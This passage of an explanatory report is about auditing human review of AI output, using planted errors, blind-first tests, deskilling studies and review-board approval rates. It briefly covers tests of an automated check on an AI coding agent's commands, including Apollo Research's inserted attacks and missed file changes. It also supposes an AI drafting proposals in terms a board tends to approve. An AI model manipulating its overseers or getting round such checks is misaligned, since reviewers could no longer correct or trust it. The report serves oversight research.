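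Testers also did worse as sessions went on, stopping about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. A reviewer at the benefits agency reaches her fiftieth claim halfway through the day. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a similar pattern in a study of airport screeners, who began to miss more planted images after ten minutes when their workload was high. The EU limits X-ray inspection to 20 minutes at a time for this reason, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that researchers know little about how performance changes over time. Tiredness may not explain the whole fall in Anthropic's experiment, because testers who click quickly also reach 50 prompts sooner.

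With 1,053 testers, the main result has little sampling error: the 95 per cent interval around 13.6 per cent runs from about 12 to 16. It is less clear how well the result applies to other people. Paid testers in a test environment have no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the experiment measures the group and cannot identify careful individuals. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the check. Anyone deciding whether to replace human review with the check would need both rates.

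Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for. Real use avoids the problem of the artificial setting, but the conflict of interest remains, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who choose auto mode.

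The 89 per cent figure also depends on which commands Anthropic planted. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. The check missed far more than the 17 per cent Anthropic had reported for real traffic, especially because it did not monitor changes to files.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

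In an earlier experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues planted errors in the advice that doctors received (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists took to be an AI system, and to rate on a standard scale how suspicious each image looked. The suggestions for the first ten images were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

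| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups scored about the same when the suggestions were right, so no one could have told from ordinary results how much each group depended on the suggestions. Experience helped when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of those images.

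The first column does not show how well the radiologists read without AI, because they never did so in this experiment, as Diagnostic Imaging noted in its report on the study. Some of the gap could also be due to the 12 images being harder. The AI's suggestions were wrong ten times as often as those of the benefits agency's AI, which should have made attentive radiologists more suspicious.

A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, the inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Three readers per group are too few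 to show that experience reliably protects against this bias.

Whether the AI misses a problem or flags a false one may matter more. In a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues, radiologists typically found 71 per cent of cancers, but only 39 per cent when the AI wrongly marked nothing, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Eye tracking showed that they also looked less at the cancers in those cases. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that they coped well when the AI marked something harmless. If caseworkers behave similarly, they will be worst at catching drafts that omit a problem, which is another reason to plant omissions.

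*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical evidence and concludes that support for this kind of harm comes mostly from small or weakly designed studies, so the size of the harm in ordinary practice is uncertain. It also describes large randomised trials in which AI helped doctors find more breast cancers and more bowel growths. Planted errors show what happens when the AI is wrong, so an overall judgement also has to count the more frequent occasions when it is right.

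### What nine catches out of 60 mean

Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers catch 9 of the 60 planted errors. Their measured catch rate is 9 ÷ 60, or 15 per cent. Another 60 plants would give a somewhat different number by chance, so the auditor needs a range. The usual first step is the standard error, where p is the measured rate and n the number of plants:

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 60) = 0.046

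Going about two standard errors either side of the observed catch rate gives a range of 6 to 24 per cent. This method is slightly inaccurate for small samples. Wilson's method is better, and gives a 95 per cent interval of 8 to 26 per cent. The agency promised to catch 20 errors in 30, or 67 per cent. Sixty planted errors are therefore enough to show that it has broken this promise, provided that they are no harder to catch than real ones.

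The auditor would need about 340 planted errors to measure a catch rate near 67 per cent to within 5 percentage points. Results for separate types of error are less precise. If the reviewers had caught 7 of the 30 wrongful refusals and 2 of the 30 wrong awards, the intervals would be about 12 to 41 per cent and 2 to 21 per cent. That would be a reason to investigate awards further, but not proof that reviewers neglect them.

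A team that catches none of the planted errors may still have a catch rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of missing all n planted errors is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A team that catches none of 60 could therefore still have a true catch rate as high as about 5 per cent. Likewise, a team that catches all 60 could still be missing one error in 20.

The test says very little about individual reviewers, who see only six plants each. A reviewer who misses all six could still have a true catch rate of nearly 40 per cent. Buser and colleagues measured this problem for airport screeners using reliability, the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them instead of chance. They found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. If one test has reliability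 r, a test k times as long has reliability

kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r)

Increasing the number of images from 100 to 200 raises reliability from 0.7 to 0.82, which is high enough for scores that have consequences for the person. Cutting the number from 100 to six lowers reliability to 0.12. If caseworkers differ from each other about as much as screeners do, a ranking of the ten reviewers on six plants each would be almost entirely luck. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier recommended pooling results and using a large, representative stock of threat images.

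### Better judgement or more suspicion

A reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Wauters (2026) observed this in a browser game where players approve or deny an AI agent's commands against the clock (*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*). Over about 40,000 plays, 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

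The auditor therefore also needs the false alarm rate. It is quicker to have senior caseworkers recheck overrides that reviewers have already made than to hide correct recommendations in the queue. False alarms are so rare that 60 hidden correct recommendations would probably produce only one. The agency's reviewers make 20 overrides a day, or 400 in the month of the test. Suppose the senior caseworkers recheck 100 of these, excluding overrides of planted errors, and find that 22 corrected a real error and 78 rejected a correct recommendation.

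That works out at 4.4 of the 30 real errors caught each day, and 15.6 false alarms. The catch rate of 15 per cent matches the result for the planted errors, which suggests that they were about as difficult as real ones. The reviewers leave 25.6 errors uncorrected and add 15.6 new ones, so the agency makes about 41 wrong decisions a day, compared with 30 for the AI alone. If the true catch rate were 26 per cent, the top of the interval, the total would still be 34 with the same 20 overrides a day.

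Suppose the director now tells reviewers to be stricter, and the catch rate rises to 40 per cent. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether they have become better at recognising errors or merely readier to reject. Psychologists separate the two with a measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. The calculation assumes that the reviewer's levels of suspicion follow a normal curve for correct recommendations and another of the same width for wrong ones. If d′ is 0, she cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones. For the agency's present rates, d′ is −1.04 − (−2.14), or 1.1.

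| | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Wrong decisions a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 15% | 1.6% | 1.1 | 41 |
| Stricter, with the same sensitivity | 40% | 8.7% | 1.1 | 102 |
| The agency's targets | 67% | 1.0% | 2.7 | 20 |

If the reviewers have only become more suspicious, they reject about 84 correct recommendations a day and the number of wrong decisions more than doubles. An agency that published only its catch rate would report this as progress. Reviewers can't meet the targets just by being told to be stricter, because they would need to be much better at telling good drafts from bad.

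Real results need the same correction for false alarms. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44 per cent of planted errors overall, nearly three times the agency's rate, but they also objected to 10 per cent of the AI's correct ratings, so their d′ is about 1.1, like the agency's.

### What spoils the test

A high score may show only that the planted errors were easy. Players in Wauters's game missed 12 per cent of obviously destructive commands, such as deleting everything on the computer, but 35 per cent of commands that read files holding passwords and keys. They missed one command 65 per cent of the time. It ran a script with a harmless, familiar name, although the log just above the prompt showed that the script sent data to an outside address. An auditor could get a high or low score from the same players by choosing different commands.

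Planting errors frequently also inflates the catch rate, because people are better at finding things they expect to find. About a third of the commands in the game were threats, and players missed roughly one in three. Anthropic's testers saw one threat each and missed six in seven. The commands and the people differed, so frequency can't account for the whole gap, but a reviewer who sees a planted error every few minutes is no longer doing her ordinary job.

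The benefits agency therefore has to choose between a realistic test and a quick one. If it planted three errors a day, it would need 333 working days to give every reviewer 100. At the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, it would need 35, but the number of errors in the queue would nearly double. Airports plant threats partly to keep screeners alert for weapons that almost never appear. An agency could likewise plant errors permanently to keep reviewers attentive, but its catch rate would then describe reviewers working under that system, and could fall if the planting stopped.

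Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, each type of machine had a stock of about 1,000 threat images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. Scores still rose over the four years, and the data could not show whether screeners had become better at finding weapons or had learned to recognise the images. As more screeners neared a perfect score, the test became worse at distinguishing between them. By the last half-year, it took 189 images per screener, up from 93, to reach a reliability of 0.7. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90 per cent.

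At the agency, an out-of-date benefit rate or an unusual reference number could reveal that a claim was planted. After the test, the auditor can show the reviewers a mixture of planted and real claims and ask them which were planted. If they do much better than chance, the catch rate probably overstates how well they catch real errors.

She can also hold back some of the planted errors for a later test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, did this when it tested Anthropic's automated check by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic the attacks that had succeeded, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo then tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened check caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version had missed, so the improvement extended beyond the examples Anthropic had been shown. An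 agency that trains reviewers on the errors they missed should also retest them on new ones.

Planted errors also go out of date when the AI changes. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) describes a face recognition study in which people checked pairs of faces that the software had wrongly matched. At the strictest setting, the software made fewer of these mistakes, but people caught them at less than half the rate they did at looser settings. The strangers it still confused presumably looked very alike. A better AI can therefore leave its reviewers with fewer but harder errors, and planted errors based on last year's mistakes would overstate how well reviewers catch this year's. The agency should collect new examples after every major software update.

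An auditor can't plant an error that nobody has thought of. She can find some of these by having experienced caseworkers thoroughly recheck a random sample of approved claims. Rechecking 500 claims at half an hour each will take 250 hours and find about 13 real errors that the reviewers missed. She can add any new types to the next set of planted errors. Rechecking will rarely uncover a fault that affects one claim in 10,000, because a sample of 500 has a 5 per cent chance of containing one. Airports face a similar limit, which is one reason Buser and colleagues want them to keep sending people through with real objects. Those tests also cover hand searches, and they remind screeners that a bag can still hold a weapon after the machine has removed a fake one.

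Planted errors also require a known right answer. Two careful caseworkers may disagree about whether a claimant had a good reason for sending a form late, so an auditor could not plant either decision as an error. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested experts on choices between two defensible options, so it could measure how often people followed the AI but not how often they were right.

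## Fourth step: compare decisions made with and without the AI

When a reviewer approves a planted error, she may have missed it, or she may have noticed something wrong and accepted the AI's draft anyway. The catch rate is the same either way, but the remedies differ. To tell the two apart, an auditor has to know what the reviewer would have decided without the AI.

Ordinary records can't show what people would have decided without the AI. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians chose one of the AI's suggested diagnoses 84.2 per cent of the time. They had access to the suggestions when they chose, so the figure measures how often they agreed with the AI but not whether they would have reached the same diagnosis alone.

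### The blind-first method

In a blind-first test, the reviewer works through the original documents and records a decision before she sees the AI's output. She then sees the output and makes her final decision. The software has to lock her first decision, or she could later edit it to match the AI's output.

The AI must not see her first decision either. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) simulated consultations in which clinicians shared their own diagnoses and plans with AI models. This input sometimes improved the models' recommendations and sometimes made them worse. At the benefits agency, the AI should therefore finish its draft before the reviewer starts.

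People who return to a file may change their minds because they notice something new, regardless of the AI's output. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) reports a field experiment with 86 caseworkers at Swiss job centres. The caseworkers forecast how long each person would stay unemployed, then saw an algorithm's forecast for a random half of the cases. About three months later, they had revised their forecasts in both halves, with only small differences between the two. Without the cases where caseworkers saw no algorithmic forecast, revisions that would have happened anyway would have looked like an effect of the algorithm. The benefits agency can guard against this mistake by giving reviewers a random share of the files a second time without the AI's output.

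The influence rate is the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the final decision follows the person's own judgement. An auditor can calculate it without knowing who was right, so it also works for claims on which careful caseworkers disagree, where the auditor could not plant an error.

### Two objections out of 40

Suppose the agency's ten reviewers judge 200 files blind, 20 each. The auditor chooses mostly complicated claims, because a random 200 would contain only about six wrong recommendations. The reviewers disagree with the AI on 40 files. Once they have seen its output, the final decision follows the AI in 38 of them:

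influence rate = 2 ÷ 40 = 5 per cent

With only 40 disagreements, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 1 to 17 per cent, so the rate is low even at the upper end.

Two senior caseworkers then work out the right answer to each of the 40 files without knowing which answer came from the reviewer and which from the AI. They find that the reviewer was right in 12 and the AI in 28. The reviewers kept only two of their objections, so they gave up at least 10 of the 12 that were correct.

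Each of the 38 changes of mind went either from wrong to right or from right to wrong. How many went each way depends on which two objections the reviewers kept.

| Objections kept | Changes from wrong to right | Changes from right to wrong | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sound | 28 | 10 | 10 |
| One sound, one mistaken | 27 | 11 | 12 |
| Both mistaken | 26 | 12 | 14 |

On these 40 files, the reviewers alone would have made 28 wrong decisions and the AI alone would have made 12. With the AI's output, the reviewers did much better than they would have alone, but they made at most two fewer wrong decisions than the AI and may not have improved on it at all.

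The test also helps to locate the problem. On the 12 files where the AI was wrong, the reviewers had worked out the right answer without the AI. They then kept at most 17 per cent of those answers, which is close to their 15 per cent catch rate for planted errors. More training in the benefit rules would do little, because the reviewers already knew the right answers and gave them up. In everyday work, they have only 4.2 minutes per claim, which may also stop them from finding the error. The auditor can check this by repeating part of the test at normal speed.

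She should also recheck some of the 160 files on which the reviewers and the AI agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. If reviewers gradually learn to judge files the way the AI does, disagreements will become rare and the influence rate will be calculated from very few cases.

### When deferring is the right choice

A low influence rate is not a fault in itself. The AI was right in 28 of the 40 disputed files, so a reviewer who could not tell which of her objections were right would do best to drop them all.

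How often she should defer depends on how accurate she and the AI are. Suppose a decision has only two possible answers, the person alone gets a share h wrong, and the AI gets a share m wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, then whenever they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one who is right are

h(1 − m) to m(1 − h)

If she is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the AI 3 per cent, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are 0.097 to 0.027, or 78 per cent. If both are equally accurate, each is right in half of their disagreements. If the AI is less accurate than she is, she should usually keep her own decision. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, cites a comparison of this kind. An American tool that scores defendants before trial recommended cash bail too readily and misclassified defendants more often than the judges did alone.

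The ideal influence rate is the share of disagreements in which the person is right, which is 30 per cent in the agency's test. But reviewers could reach that rate and still do badly. If they kept exactly their 12 sound objections, all 40 final decisions would be right. If they kept 12 mistaken objections and dropped the sound ones, only 16 would be right. The gain over the AI alone is the number of sound objections kept minus the number of mistaken ones kept, so the auditor needs both counts.

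People can also have too much influence. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for doctors who could use GPT-4, an older language model, and 74 per cent for those who could not. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this explanation.

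Child welfare officials also kept their influence over decisions. Eiermann and Fitzpatrick, in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change a decision to match a risk score, partly because the score did not account for the family's circumstances, though they did not object to such tools in principle. This oversight is not ceremonial, but we can't tell from a high influence rate alone whether it made children safer.

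### Listening to hearts with a failing AI

An experiment published in November 2026 tested whether deciding first helps people to resist an AI that has stopped working properly. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They call the participants physicians, but 37.5 per cent were final-year medical students and another 40 per cent were junior doctors working under supervision.

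Half the participants, chosen at random, saw the AI's recommendation before they listened. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and 0. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

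As the AI's accuracy fell, participants' accuracy fell too, from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. The unaided baseline, which is how accurately the same people decide without seeing the AI's output, did not decline significantly. So the recordings had not become harder. The participants who decided first could still classify them as well as before, but did worse because they gave up correct answers.

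Only 12.5 per cent of participants mentioned the AI's decline without prompting, and only 37.5 per cent reported it when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who decided first were right 52 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Only two answers were possible, so these figures are also the shares of the AI's recommendations that each group rejected. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the group deciding first would do better. Each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely, so the 95 per cent interval for the 12.5-point gap runs from about −2 to 27. The result is weak evidence that deciding first does harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely in those conditions.

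The confidence ratings suggest why people deferred to the AI. Among those who decided first, confidence in their own initial answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, even though those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues' tentative explanation is that people came to doubt themselves after repeatedly disagreeing with a system they believed to be 96 per cent accurate.

They also list several limits. Participants had one narrow task in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and no other clinical information. The AI's accuracy fell quickly and always in the same order, whereas a real fault might be subtle or come and go. The last block combined a useless AI with mismatched pictures, so the experiment can't show which of the two mattered more. Tiredness and time pressure in real work would probably also make faults harder to detect.

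The baseline is also inexact, because only the group that decided first gave unaided answers. The other group might have done somewhat better or worse alone, but random assignment makes a large difference unlikely.

The participants had trouble meeting both standards for successful oversight. When the AI was 90 per cent accurate, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. When it was less accurate, they did better than the AI but worse than the unaided baseline.

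### Does deciding first help elsewhere?

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice is one form of what designers call cognitive forcing, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. The evidence on whether cognitive forcing works is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which it reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least when people made a single decision. But three such measures failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

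In five experiments with 731 people, described in the same summary, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem. For this reason, a draft that links to the letter on page 43 may help at the agency, while a page of fluent reasoning that takes half an hour to verify probably will not.

Two medical studies disagree about whether deciding first makes people more or less likely to agree with the AI. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion.

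*Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders, then saw an AI's suggestions and could revise their answers. Their final diagnoses followed the AI's closely, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.88, where 1 means the specialist and the AI were right and wrong on the same cases. For three other junior specialists, who had the AI's suggestions from the start, the correlations were between 0.29 and 0.60.

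Huang and colleagues also found that, after seeing the AI's output, doctors corrected 35 to 47 per cent of their initially wrong diagnoses (the correction rate). All five changed a smaller share of their initially right diagnoses to wrong ones (the misleading rate). The specialists' accuracy rose from an average of about 35 per cent to between 48 and 56 per cent, while the AI alone reached 57 per cent. The groups were tiny and consisted of different people, so it is unclear how much of the difference in agreement came from the order of the steps.

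Training has not solved the problem either. In a trial that Sánchez describes, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received advice with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the harm without preventing it.

A different design has the AI withhold advice on some decisions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested this with people making a series of personal finance decisions. When the AI advised on every decision, people became less likely to accept its advice over time, although the advice was always appropriate. When it advised on only some, they stayed more engaged, apparently because evaluating advice is tiring. Since none of the advice was wrong, the experiment can't show whether withholding some of it would help people catch errors. But withholding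 advice would give the benefits agency a steady supply of unaided decisions to measure.

On this evidence, the agency can use the blind-first method to measure its reviewers' performance, but should not assume the method will improve it. The method may change how reviewers respond to the AI, so the auditor should also compare its results with how often reviewers catch planted errors in the ordinary queue.

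### Influence that the final decision does not show

An AI can change what officials do without changing their stated judgements. The Swiss experiment covered 3,183 job seekers in 2013 and 2014. The job centres wanted caseworkers to give more attention to people at risk of long unemployment, but caseworkers who saw the algorithm's forecasts became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month for people predicted to find work quickly.

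Arni and Körtner suggest that the caseworkers were avoiding blame. If someone with a favourable forecast remained unemployed, a supervisor could see the forecast and conclude that the caseworker had not tried hard enough. Caseworkers who had only their own optimistic forecasts did not shift their effort in this way. This explanation fits the pattern, but the experiment did not measure what caseworkers feared.

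The algorithm also predicted poorly, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, compared with 3.3 per cent for the caseworkers' own forecasts. Even so, it changed whom the caseworkers met. The benefits agency should therefore check whether an AI risk score changes how reviewers divide their time between claims, as well as whether it changes their decisions.

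### Skill after months of working with AI

The unaided baseline can change if reviewers lose practice and then rely on the AI even more. The best-known measurement of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen and switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

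In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The detection rate can fall because doctors miss more adenomas or because fewer patients have any, and nobody knows how many of these patients had them. A drop in the number of patients with adenomas is a serious possibility here, because Poland suspended its bowel screening programme just as the second period began, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed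 out in a comment republished by Science Media Centre Spain that the heavier workload could by itself have lowered the detection rate.

The results with AI suggest the same thing. In the second period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, still below their earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection, so the patients in the second period may simply have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues instead suspect that doctors working without AI in the earlier trials had already lost some skill, which made the software look better than it was.

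The largest falls also came at the two centres with the highest starting rates. Some of this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The study had no comparison centres that never adopted AI. The researchers called their work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents in the same journal.

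A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors before, during and after a period with AI. It analysed 5,013 examinations and counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After the AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
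| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first period and the last. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because three of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last period. The inexperienced doctors were also still learning, so ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* described that study as a reassuring signal.

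The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors used AI on some days and not on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors may have become less watchful without losing skill. That would still matter at the benefits agency, where reviewers have to check drafts while the AI is in daily use. Spotting a growth on a screen is quite different from applying benefit rules to a pile of documents, so neither study shows how quickly a caseworker's skill would fade.

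### Regular work without the AI

Several authors want professionals to work without AI at set times. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule this practice and track performance with and without AI separately. Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose periodic "AI-off" tests for trainee surgeons. They cite aviation, where the American regulator expects pilots to keep up their manual flying even though automation does much of the flying. These are proposals, and Sánchez notes that tests of unaided competence still need to be evaluated as a safety measure.

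At the benefits agency, each reviewer could spend one day a month making an initial decision on each claim before seeing the AI's draft. At half an hour per claim, she would complete 14, so the ten reviewers would produce 140 unaided decisions a month, or 1,680 a year. While one reviewer is away from the ordinary queue, the other nine would have about 3.8 minutes per claim instead of 4.2. Claimants would still benefit from an accurate AI, because the reviewer sees its draft before making the final decision.

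The agency can then watch the trend. In the 200-file test, the reviewers alone made 28 errors, assuming that the files on which they agreed with the AI were all correct. That is an unaided accuracy of 86 per cent. Suppose a second test a year later, with equally difficult claims, gives 82 per cent. Suppose also that the agency considers 74 per cent the lowest level at which its staff could safely take over if the AI failed. If accuracy keeps falling by 4 points a year, the time from the first test until it reaches that level is

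(86 − 74) ÷ 4 = 3 years

This estimate is very uncertain. With 200 files in each test, the 95 per cent interval for the yearly change runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 3, so accuracy could fall to 74 per cent in about 13 months, or never. If the same 4-point fall were measured on 1,680 equally difficult decisions a year, the range would be about two to eight years, assuming the decisions are independent.

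More data can't show that the decline will follow a straight line. Skill may drop quickly at first and then level off, or hold steady while experienced people remain and fall sharply when they leave. If the decline in the Polish figures, 6 points in about three months, continued in a straight line, the doctors would find no adenomas less than a year later. The average can also fall because two good reviewers retire, even if nobody has lost skill, so the auditor should follow the same people from test to test.

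The trend is more useful for deciding when to test again than for predicting the year when reviewers will no longer be able to cope. If accuracy could plausibly reach the danger level 13 months after the first test, the agency should not wait a year before the second.

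## Examining review boards and safety committees

The benefits agency also has a review board, which decides whether managers may change the AI system. It considers two proposals at each monthly meeting, such as a software update or a plan to pay more claims without a caseworker's review. Suppose it approved all 24 proposals last year.

A board is harder to test than a caseworker because it makes few decisions, and one mistake can affect thousands of claimants. Even a board that refuses 12 per cent of proposals in the long run would approve 24 in a row about one time in 20, and 24 proposals are too few for an auditor to hide 60 planted errors among them. Board members also depend on papers written by others, much as caseworkers depend on the AI's summary. The board may also have an effect before it meets, because staff drop proposals that they expect it to refuse.

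### Anticipated refusal

Suppose an approval is worth 1 to the team behind a proposal, while a refusal costs the team 4 in wasted work and lost standing. If p is the chance of refusal, the team's expected gain from submitting is

(1 − p) − 4p = 1 − 5p

With these invented figures, the team submits only if p is below 0.2. If the team can predict the board's decisions well, it submits what will pass and drops or rewrites the rest. A strict but consistent board may therefore refuse almost nothing, while an erratic one refuses more because the team can't predict its decisions.

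A board that approves every proposal without reading it never refuses any, but its chair can claim that staff know better than to submit bad ones. To check this, the auditor asks project teams for proposals they abandoned or rewrote, with emails or notes from the time explaining why. She also asks how the teams knew what the board would refuse. They could have learned it from a past refusal, a written rule or a member's advice. If they can't point to anything like this, fear of the board probably had little effect on them.

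Anticipation can also go wrong when an AI drafts the proposals. If staff give it the minutes of past meetings, it can describe a risky plan in terms that members have tended to approve. The refusal rate would then fall even though the plans had not improved.

### The surveillance court's approval rate

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides, largely in secret, whether the government may monitor people to gather foreign intelligence. It has a reputation as a rubber stamp. In 2025 it approved all 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and modified the orders in only eight, according to the Department of Justice (2026).

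The same report gives a second count, from the federal courts' administrative office, that starts at an earlier stage. The court received 257 proposed applications for electronic surveillance or physical searches. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. By this count, the court changed or refused 39 per cent of the proposed applications.

The counts differ because most of the argument happens before the final application. Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the process in letters to Congress. The government normally sends a near-final draft at least seven days before it wants a decision. A court lawyer looks for weaknesses, often phones the Justice Department with questions, and writes an analysis for the judge. The judge forms a preliminary view, which court staff pass on to the government. The government can then change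 the draft, submit it unchanged, drop it or ask for a hearing. If it drops the draft because the judge seems likely to refuse, there is no final application to count.

From July to September 2013, the court's questions or actions led to substantive changes in 24.4 per cent of the matters before it. Walton accepted that it could be a "judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court alone had caused it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck, quoted in the technology magazine CIO, considered the figure "practically useless" without a better idea of how hard the court had pushed back. Shortening the surveillance and asking for an extra fact may count equally towards the total.

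Trends in denials can mislead too. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court denied 26 applications in full in 2017, after rejecting only 21 in its previous 40 years or so. But the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts began counting under a law passed in 2015, and its yearly *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* goes back only to that year. Some of the apparent jump may come from counting drafts that earlier statistics left out.

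High approval rates also occur outside secret courts. Walton pointed out that judges refused only five of 13,593 applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps between 2008 and 2012, and that those courts also discuss draft applications with the government first.

The court evidently influences many applications, but outsiders would need to read the drafts to judge whether it stops unjustified surveillance. The benefits agency's auditor can read the drafts that went to its board. Suppose she finds that the board's questions led to changes in five of the 24 proposals. Four of the changes affected only the wording, but the fifth halved the number of claims that the AI could pay without review. So although the board refused no proposals that year, it had a real effect at least once.

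### Six indicators for a board

The auditor can look for influence in six places. Each can also mislead her.

| What to examine | Evidence of real influence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals altered, delayed or refused | Changes of substance that began with a member's question | Staff may include an obvious flaw for the board to remove |
| Who wrote the papers | The board's own staff write a separate analysis, and authors disclose any use of AI | The board's staff may use the same AI |
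| Access to raw evidence | Members open test results and case files | Members may have access but never use it |
| Power to commission tests | The board has a budget for tests and has spent it | The project team may choose the tester |
| Treatment of dissenters | They keep their seats, and someone answers their objections | Members may have learned not to dissent |
| Cost of a refusal | The organisation lost money or time and still complied | The board may refuse only projects that managers had already given up on |

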